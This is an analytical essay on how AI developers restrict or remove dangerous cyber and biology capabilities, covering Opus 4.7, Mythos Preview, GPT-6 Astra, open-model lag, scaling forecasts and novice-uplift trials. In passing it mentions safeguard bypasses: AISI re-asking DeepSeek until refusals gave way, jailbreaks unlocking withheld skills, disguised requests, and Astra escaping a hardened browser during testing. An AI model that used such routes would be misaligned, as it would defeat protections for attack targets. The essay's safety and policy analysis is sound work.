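Opus 4.7 is the only 2026 case in which the developer says it tried to reduce the capability itself. Anthropic released the model a week after announcing Glasswing. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than other skills. The release announcement does not describe the method. Anthropic says it also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.

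The table shows the percentage scores that thezvi took from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description. In the Firefox test, it has to turn known crashes into working exploits.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| CyberGym | 74 | 73 | 83 |
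| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8 | 1.2 | 72 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. Models that program better usually also hack better, so one would expect flat cyber scores if the reduction had worked. However, Opus 4.7 partly succeeded in the Firefox test 45.2 percent of the time, about twice as often as Opus 4.6 (22.8 percent).

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The Firefox test has 250 trials, so the two Opus models' rates of full success correspond to two and three exploits. The measurements also changed between reports. *Section 3*, a summary of the Mythos Preview report, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67 percent, seven points lower than the figure published about a week later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, puts Opus 4.7's partial successes in the Firefox test at 35.2 percent. Changes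 of this size could easily hide a reduction of a few points.

Even perfect measurements would not isolate the effect of the training meant to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability. Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways, and Mythos Preview is more capable overall, so it would probably have outscored Opus 4.7 even without the reduction. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train an otherwise identical Opus 4.7 without the reduction and compare the two on both hacking and ordinary programming, as the filtering experiments did with their pairs of models. Without that comparison, the scores are consistent with either a useful reduction or no reduction.

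Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, produced full exploits in 8.8 percent of the Firefox trials and at least partly succeeded in 68.8 percent. Anthropic may have stopped trying to reduce the capability, or general improvements may have outweighed its efforts. Anthropic says that the later Opus 5 had no specific cyber training but was still better than Opus 4.8, probably because of general gains. A developer that wanted to limit cyber skills would therefore have to keep counteracting gains from the rest of its training.

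The safeguards had a much larger effect than any visible effect of the capability reduction. With the safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1 to 7.1 percent and Opus 4.8's from 78.8 to 1.0 percent, and neither model scored any points on the Firefox test. The benchmark tasks are recognisable security exercises, so these figures measure how well the safeguards block undisguised work, and a user who disguises a request may do better.

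### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI did not have to withhold the model's writing, research and ordinary programming abilities from everyone else.

Astra's narrower restriction depends more on safeguards. Ordinary customers use a model that has the withheld skills, and one successful jailbreak could unlock those skills. The British tests, in which Astra carried out simulated attacks with its classifiers off, confirm that OpenAI had left the skills in the model. By contrast, someone outside Glasswing would have to get into a partner's account or steal the weights to use Mythos Preview at all. OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

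The next table classifies the five releases by what happened to the hazard.

| Release | Effect on the hazard | Where the capability remained | Who bore the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Restricted for nine months | OpenAI's computers, then anyone's | OpenAI, then people exposed to machine-written spam and fake news |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Removed in part, then partly restored | Older versions that people had downloaded | People whom others depicted in sexual images without consent |
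| Mythos Preview | Restricted | Anthropic's computers, with access for partners | Anthropic and its partners, and users of unrepaired software |
| Opus 4.7 | Restricted; any reduction is unproven | The model on general sale, behind safeguards | Targets of anyone who gets past the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted | The released model, behind safeguards | Targets of anyone who gets past the safeguards or abuses full access |

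### How a restriction moves risk

In the National Research Council's example of risk shifting, a plant installs a smaller storage tank and has to switch from rail deliveries to trucks. Suppose it uses 900 tons of the chemical a year, which could arrive in ten rail cars carrying 90 tons each or a hundred trucks carrying 9 tons each. With trucks, the worst spill in transit would be a tenth as large, but there would be ten times as many journeys. If every journey were equally risky and an accident spilled the whole load, the average amount spilled in transit would stay the same. The smaller tank would make the plant's neighbours safer, while drivers and people living along the road would face more frequent accidents.

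Restricting an AI capability can similarly protect some people and leave others worse off. There is good evidence that some defenders go without tools they could use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme added about 150 organisations in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme's 200 or so members were one in a thousand. Many others benefit when a member repairs software they use, but a hospital with its own unusual software gets little from repairs to Firefox.

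A restriction may have affected Hugging Face's defense during an attack. In *Claude Opus 5*, a post about a later model, thezvi writes that, as he understands the reports, the company tried to respond to the July break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He is surprised that it had not applied for the exemption that Anthropic offers security professionals. The account is second-hand, and he blames Hugging Face rather than the restriction. But an exemption helps only defenders who apply before they need it, and they don't choose when they are attacked.

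Researchers also lose access, because Anthropic blocks exploit development by default. A security tester without an exemption can expect the same blocks that reduced the Firefox scores to zero. This suggests that the safeguards block legitimate work, but there is no count of the researchers affected or of those whose applications Anthropic rejected. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic loosened its safeguards to permit some work on flaws in source code, which suggests it thought the earlier rules were too strict.

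Some users respond to a restriction by moving to a less guarded model. Stable Diffusion provides some evidence, since many people who disliked version 2.0 stayed with version 1.5. The 2026 cyber restrictions could plausibly have the same effect, but there is no evidence of this yet. Someone whom Claude refuses can try an open-weight model, which may be less capable but has no company watching for misuse. The original developer would then learn less about attackers, though the restriction would still make the attackers' work harder.

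Restricting access also lets the developer choose who benefits. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, and one partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, help that a rival bank outside the programme didn't have. These reports are evidence that partners gained an advantage, but they include no case of a partner using its access to harm a competitor. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure could affect very large numbers of people, which is a reasonable way to reduce harm but favours organisations that are already large.

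### Whether removal tools help censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, object to the methods themselves. They argue that the techniques developers use to keep weapons instructions out of a model can keep political facts out just as well, and they think governments and the companies that train models are the most likely to misuse these techniques. Their examples range from data filtering, which changes what a model knows but requires control of the whole training process, to hidden instructions and output filters, which require few resources but are easier to get around.

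Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies censor their models by removing "problematic" material from training data and building lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly also requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Some Western models withhold information when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to government control of the Chinese text available for training.

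The evidence that safety research has made censorship easier is weaker. China's rules on generative AI date from 2023, and the press reports on keyword filtering from 2024. The main experiments on filtering out dangerous biology appeared in 2025, so the censors evidently did not need them. Ball and Hackemann are mostly concerned about the future, when better classifiers would let censors remove whole viewpoints as well as particular words. They acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model, and that courts in democracies may prevent some abuses.

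Even so, the objection applies especially to removal. When a model refuses, the user learns that an answer exists and may be able to get it with a jailbreak. Ball and Hackemann note that some people would value jailbreaks as insurance against censorship. But if a model never learned about a massacre, no jailbreak can reveal it, and the user may not notice that anything is missing. The properties that make filtering attractive for keeping dangerous biology out of a model would also make it attractive to a censor.

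Data filtering has the same weaknesses when it is used for censorship. A user can give a filtered model the missing facts by pasting a banned article into the prompt, and anyone with the weights and a few history books could retrain it. Both methods require the user to already have the material. Historical material is easier to get than unpublished research on viruses, but it is hard to get in a country that also censors books.

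Ball and Hackemann don't want researchers to stop working on alignment. They recommend competition between models, public tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of developers' methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Full public disclosure would be risky in biology because a list of everything the filter removed could help someone retrain the model. An auditor could read the list privately and confirm that it contains virology papers and no political history.

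## How fast a withheld capability reappears elsewhere

Leaving a dangerous capability out of one model protects people only until somebody else supplies it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Emptying a phosgene tank protects a chemical plant's neighbours from that tank even if a competitor abroad builds ten new ones, because the gas can't travel that far, whereas a model from a distant developer can reach anyone with an internet connection.

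### How a capability comes back

Another developer may build a withheld capability independently. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a rival that makes the same improvements may get those skills without aiming for them. The announcement also helps rivals, because they learn from it that the capability is possible.

A developer can also copy a capability by distilling a model that has it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the computing. But the copy can learn only what appears in the original's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is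 much worse at writing exploits than the leading American models. If safeguards block requests for exploits, the American models' answers contain few exploits to learn from.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to develop a restricted capability independently if it is still in the model. This is a good argument for removing a capability instead of restricting it. If the relevant material had been filtered out of the training data, the thief would still have to find it and retrain the model on it, though that can be inexpensive.

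Once a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, the capability stays available. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and whose downloaded copies OpenAI cannot recall.

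### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag with open-weight models, since no company can monitor or limit their use. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated it at four months. They used Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This is a lenient standard, because the open model only had to score higher in 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months.

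In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another closed model of about the same age. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

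A capability can also be cheaper to use when it reappears elsewhere. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round the refusals by asking again.

Kimi K3 appeared in the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, placed it significantly below the newest closed models but above GLM-5.2. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later Epoch AI estimate, puts the next leading open model, GLM-5.3, where closed models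 were six to seven months earlier.

### What the lag figures leave out

Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. Some of the difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' software can make a model perform slightly worse.

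| Measurement | What the models had to do | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, combined | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | A long simulated attack | About 7 |
| Barry | Cyber benchmarks, combined | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

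The studies also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In AISI's tests, the cyber lag has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models* finds that the general lag has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one now matches, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a capability needs to know when others will match its newest model. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump in capability. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If AISI's range of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results can't predict this. Figueiredo (2026) reported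 in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, had warned in June that open models could soon reach that level.

Some capabilities don't appear in the figures. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, which leaves out models that companies keep private. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. None of these measurements covers the ability to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, so a short lag in programming doesn't show that open models are equally close in biology.

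### How quickly training gets cheaper

The lag reflects what the best-funded open developers can do. A capability spreads further once smaller groups can afford the training. How soon that happens depends on how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls, and estimates of that decline range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at 6-fold. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, then looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing. This gave them *k*, the capability gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of computing. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models, Δ*b* a year, to better methods and data:

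yearly reduction in computing = *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) = *e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Because *k* divides the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The estimated reduction is 4-fold a year for one Meta model family and 20-fold for another, and the uncertainty across the families runs from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies how governments could restrict AI. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computing so far. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the computing needed to reach a given level falls almost 60-fold a year, while the median implies 16-fold. The rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold,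 and a critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Small samples explain some of these extremes. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing. Projecting that one-month gain over a year gives a 5¹²-fold improvement, or more than 200 million-fold.

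The estimates also measure different things. The familiar 3-fold figure, from earlier work by Ho and others, covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025, includes some later training, and measures how little compute followers need to match a level that someone has already reached. Followers can distil the leader's model, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 6-fold estimate. Catching up is the right thing to measure for a withheld capability, but followers can't distil a capability that the leader really does withhold, so the lower estimates may be more accurate.

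Epoch AI adds that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, a modern design needed about a sixth as much computing as an older one in small runs, and a twenty-sixth as much in runs 30 times as large. So a group with little computing may gain less than the averages suggest. The essay's best guess is a 10-fold improvement a year, with anything from 2-fold to 50-fold plausible.

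The table shows how long a smaller group would have to wait before a fixed computing budget was enough to obtain a capability.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Months for a group with a tenth of the leader's computing | Months for a group with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 50 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 20-fold | 9 | 18 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 13 |

In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated computing. It was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. This implies a faster rate than any in the table, but Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the comparison is only a hint that the fast rates are possible.

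### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new capability lets attackers exploit flaws in software that a million people use. The first developer to have it withholds it, and someone else releases it after a lag. The simplest estimate of the exposure avoided is the number of people multiplied by the lag, which gives 4 million person-months for a 4-month lag and 12 million for a 12-month lag.

But withholding the capability may only postpone this exposure. Suppose defenders can protect 50,000 of these people a month, so protecting all one million takes 20 months. If the developer releases the capability at once and defenders start work that day, the number of exposed people falls steadily from a million to zero, which adds up to 10 million person-months of exposure. If the developer withholds it and defenders do nothing until someone else releases it, the work still takes 20 months, and the same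 10 million person-months of exposure occur later.

If defenders instead start on the first day of the delay, only the people they haven't yet reached are exposed when it ends. For a delay of *L* months, the remaining exposure in millions of person-months is (20 − *L*)² / 40.

| Person-months of exposure avoided | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count, ignoring repairs | 4 million | 12 million |
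| Defenders wait until someone releases the capability | 0 | 0 |
| Defenders start at once | 3.6 million | 8.4 million |

If defenders make repairs quickly, a 4-month delay avoids 36 percent of the exposure and a 12-month delay avoids 84 percent. At a fifth of that speed, the 4-month delay would avoid only about 8 percent. The small number of patches early in Project Glasswing suggests that repairs could be slow.

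*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "Black October" in 2026, when critical flaws came to light and emergency responders were under strain. Lambert thinks the strain looks like the system working, as more people and money go into repairs. It could equally mean that defenders had started too late.

The example also shows a drawback of removing a capability altogether. Defenders use the delay best when they have the capability themselves, and AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the most capable closed models to prepare. If a developer trains the capability out of its model, defenders still get the delay but can't use the capability to prepare. For software flaws, restricting the capability to defenders may therefore be better than removing it, provided nobody steals the weights. Dangerous knowledge of pathogens is different, because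 most defenders need vaccines and detection more than a model that can describe the attack.

The delay depends on how soon the fastest developer that doesn't withhold the capability can build it. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the leading companies are roughly four months apart. If they all withheld the capability and the next developer needed 12 months, the remaining exposure in the example would fall from 6.4 million person-months to 1.6 million. If one of them didn't withhold it, the exposure would return to 6.4 million. If three companies each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping to an agreement to withhold, all three would keep to it about half the time.

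### Withholding alone and withholding together

A developer can reasonably conclude from a four-month lag that removing a capability by itself achieves only a delay. The developer loses customers, and the capability soon reappears in models with weaker safeguards. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

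The opposing view is that a delay can be very valuable, as the example shows, and that developers and governments can lengthen it. The measured lags come from a period when leading companies sold access to nearly everything they built, so followers had good models to copy. If Moonshot did rely on distillation, Kimi K3's weak exploit writing suggests that blocking one kind of answer can slow followers even without an agreement. Blocking answers won't help much with a skill that emerges from general improvement, since followers will reach it by getting better at programming.

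An agreement would also have to account for developers who try to break it secretly. MIRI has studied whether covert training, spread over many sites, could undermine international restrictions. Covert training becomes harder to prevent as training gets cheaper. An agreement that covers only the largest computing centres would, like a fixed compute cap, miss more potential violators every year.

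## Whether AI hazards can be identified before training

Removing a hazard from a plant costs least during design, but the designers have to know about the hazard by then, as chemical engineers usually do. AI developers can predict before training how well a model will perform on average, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills it will have. They can identify some hazards without predicting skills, because the danger is visible in the training data or the product's design.

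### What a chemical team knows at the design stage

A team designing a chemical plant starts with a list of the substances it will use. Someone has usually already measured their properties, such as the temperature at which a vapour ignites or the concentration that poisons people. For a new reaction, the team can measure how much heat a small sample gives off.

The team then goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and vessel by vessel in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It combines quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no flow" in a reactor's cooling-water line, the team asks what could stop the water, what the reaction would then do, and whether another design would avoid the problem. The method can miss a hazard if nobody knows the chemistry, as with the heated waste pipe that burst after more than twenty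 years of normal use.

An AI developer also has a list of ingredients, including the training text, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. But no reference book shows which skills a model will learn from them.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts how well a larger one will do. The best-established kind predicts loss, or how badly a model predicts text. A common form is:

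loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is not perfectly predictable. A developer trains several small models, works out the constants, and calculates the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of performance on rare subjects. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from papers on dangerous viruses, and a model halves its loss on those tokens from 2 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.00001, too little to notice.

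Predicting scores on particular tasks is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method also affected the trends. Scores on one test of common sense improved smoothly in one study but changed erratically in another that used some of the same training data.

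The opposing case comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted scores directly from training compute with a simple formula:

−log(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^α

Here *Q* is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and *C* is the amount of computing used. If ten times as much computing halves the left-hand side, a score of 25 percent rises to 50 percent, and another tenfold increase raises it to 71 percent. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

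The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, kept their training methods fixed, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their method can therefore predict how well larger models will perform at a skill that small models already show. It can't predict when a skill that small models lack will appear, which is the more worrying case for safety.

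Lourie, Hu and Cho later helped build a better predictor, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It is a neural network trained to continue the series of scores that a model produces as it learns. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. But it needs scores from earlier in the model's training, so it cannot make predictions before training starts.

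All these methods work best when little else changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss have similar capabilities only while the mix of training data stays the same. Developers often change the mix, and filtering also changes it. Fine-tuning adds uncertainty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely after later training, because that training often draws out abilities that were already there.

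### Whether skills appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where models do no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of these jumps in performance come from how researchers score the task.

Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if the model gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds in 11 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent it succeeds in 60 percent. Steady progress on the individual steps therefore looks like a leap to someone who scores only finished tasks.

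The leap is real for the victim of an attack, since an exploit with one wrong step doesn't work. But Schaeffer's argument suggests that testers can measure partial success earlier. In Anthropic's Firefox trials, Opus 4.6 partly succeeded far more often than it wrote a full exploit, so the partial score was a better indication of what Mythos Preview would do. Changing the scoring doesn't always help, though. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent".

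Another approach is to look inside the model for a part that has to form before the skill does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read the name "Harlow Finch" can predict "Finch" the next time it sees "Harlow". Before it can do this, the model develops a component that tracks which word came just before each word in the text.

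Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting weights. The time at which the component formed predicted almost perfectly which models would learn induction sooner, about 975 steps (15 percent of training) in advance. The loss ranked the models equally well, but only 50 steps in advance. Howe then made the component useful for another purpose in ten models and prevented them from learning induction. The component still formed in all ten, wrongly predicting that they would learn it. Combining this signal with a measure of the models' behaviour removed the false alarms.

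Howe's work is careful and includes preregistered predictions that turned out to be wrong. But Howe worked alone, used very small models, and studied a skill whose precursor other researchers had already found. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for writing exploits. The warning also comes during training, after the developer has chosen the data.

A model's knowledge of facts may be easier to forecast than its skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes work from 2023 that forecast whether a model would memorise a particular passage, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the same model.

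### How forecasters have done

People also forecast AI capabilities by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

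That score was on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change, and models may score lower on later sets. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set that size, the experts' 14 percent is about two problems, so they were too low by about three. The Institute found the same tendency to underestimate in an earlier study of three other benchmarks.

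Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions by 421 people, who did better than the previous group. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2 | 40 | 40.7 |
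| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55 | 88 | 80.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35 | 62 | 82 |

The largest error was on hacking. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

The forecasters also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. A single event can't prove that 30 percent was too low, but Epoch AI found that many of the forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Whether models give such help is a separate question from how a company rates them.

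### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers struggle to measure how dangerous a model is even after it is trained. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous procedures.

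The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group got further in most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduced chance) to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, and in the DNA task the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

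The trial fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that practical skill is the main obstacle, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect from AI. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Participants had just four hours of training in using the models, and newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

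*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer rather than in a laboratory, and found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A developer with only these results would conclude that the hazard was large, even though the laboratory trial alone might suggest that it was small.

Experts didn't foresee the laboratory result either. In a companion study, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. They expected AI to help more than it did, although forecasters have often underestimated AI's test scores.

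A trial like this takes months, and developers release new models in the meantime. To save time, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to estimate how much weight each benchmark score should get in predicting how much a model helps people, then applying those weights to a new model's scores. This is sensible in principle, but estimating the weights requires results from many trials, and large laboratory trials are rare.

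### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

Developers often act before they know whether a model is dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, and that the science of testing for such capabilities is not fully mature.

Waiting for proof of a hazard makes little sense when a mistake would cost far more than the precaution. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. They are worth buying if the chance of that attack without them is above 1 percent. No test of a new model is precise enough to show that the chance is lower.

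For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. One way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the company worried that Astra's training data had included material from the test. It built a new test from 20 recently published flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In a separate exercise led by experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

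The precaution was justified in this case, though one case isn't enough to tell how often such judgements are false alarms. It also came too late to influence what Astra learned. In December 2025, OpenAI had said it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk. That is closer to considering hazards at the design stage, but OpenAI planned to manage the risk with layers of safeguards.

### Choosing a filter before the tests

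A developer has to choose a data filter before training, but most tests need a trained model. METR found that companies typically schedule their tests during training, before release and after release. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability at any of these points can guard it, try to remove it through unlearning, or pay for another training run.

The simplest remedy is to filter as a precaution. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier added 0.83 percent to the computing used for training, so filtering first with a similar classifier saves computing on average whenever the chance of having to retrain from scratch is above about 1 in 120. That calculation leaves out what customers lose if the filter removes something useful, and the developer may never learn whether the filter was necessary.

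The modules that Roland and colleagues tested could let a developer wait until after training to decide whether to remove a capability. The developer would label the virology text before training, test the finished model with its virology module switched on, and delete the module if the results were alarming. The developer would still have to decide before training that virology was worth labelling.

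Testing the model at intervals during training gives some warning, but if a test halfway through reveals dangerous knowledge, filtering the rest of the data won't remove that knowledge from the weights. The developer would have to return to an earlier saved version and repeat the training from there. Tests of a half-trained model may also reveal little about skills that fine-tuning draws out later.

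The best way to check a filter before using it on a large model is to train two small trial models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Comparing them can reveal a faulty filter, or damage to the model's other knowledge of biology, at a small fraction of the cost of training the large model. The comparison works less well for finding hazards, because the trial models may be too small to learn the dangerous skill. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use more than 4,000 times as much computing as each of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Krajewski and colleagues tested their predictions over a 6.7-fold increase in computing. They cite one forecast over a much larger increase, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computing. Performance on some individual problems didn't follow the trend.

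None of these remedies would help if a model could work out dangerous information from harmless text. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether models can do this, and that nobody yet has a practical theory of how training data produces new abilities.

### Hazards a developer can find early

A chemical engineer can decide not to store phosgene knowing only that it is toxic and that the plant can do without it, without forecasting how many people a leak would injure. Similarly, a developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens without predicting how much they would help a novice. Developers can realistically identify hazardous knowledge before training when it belongs to a named subject, because experts can list its topics and software can search the data for them. Uncertainty about the size of the hazard still matters when the developer decides how much useful biology to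 give up.

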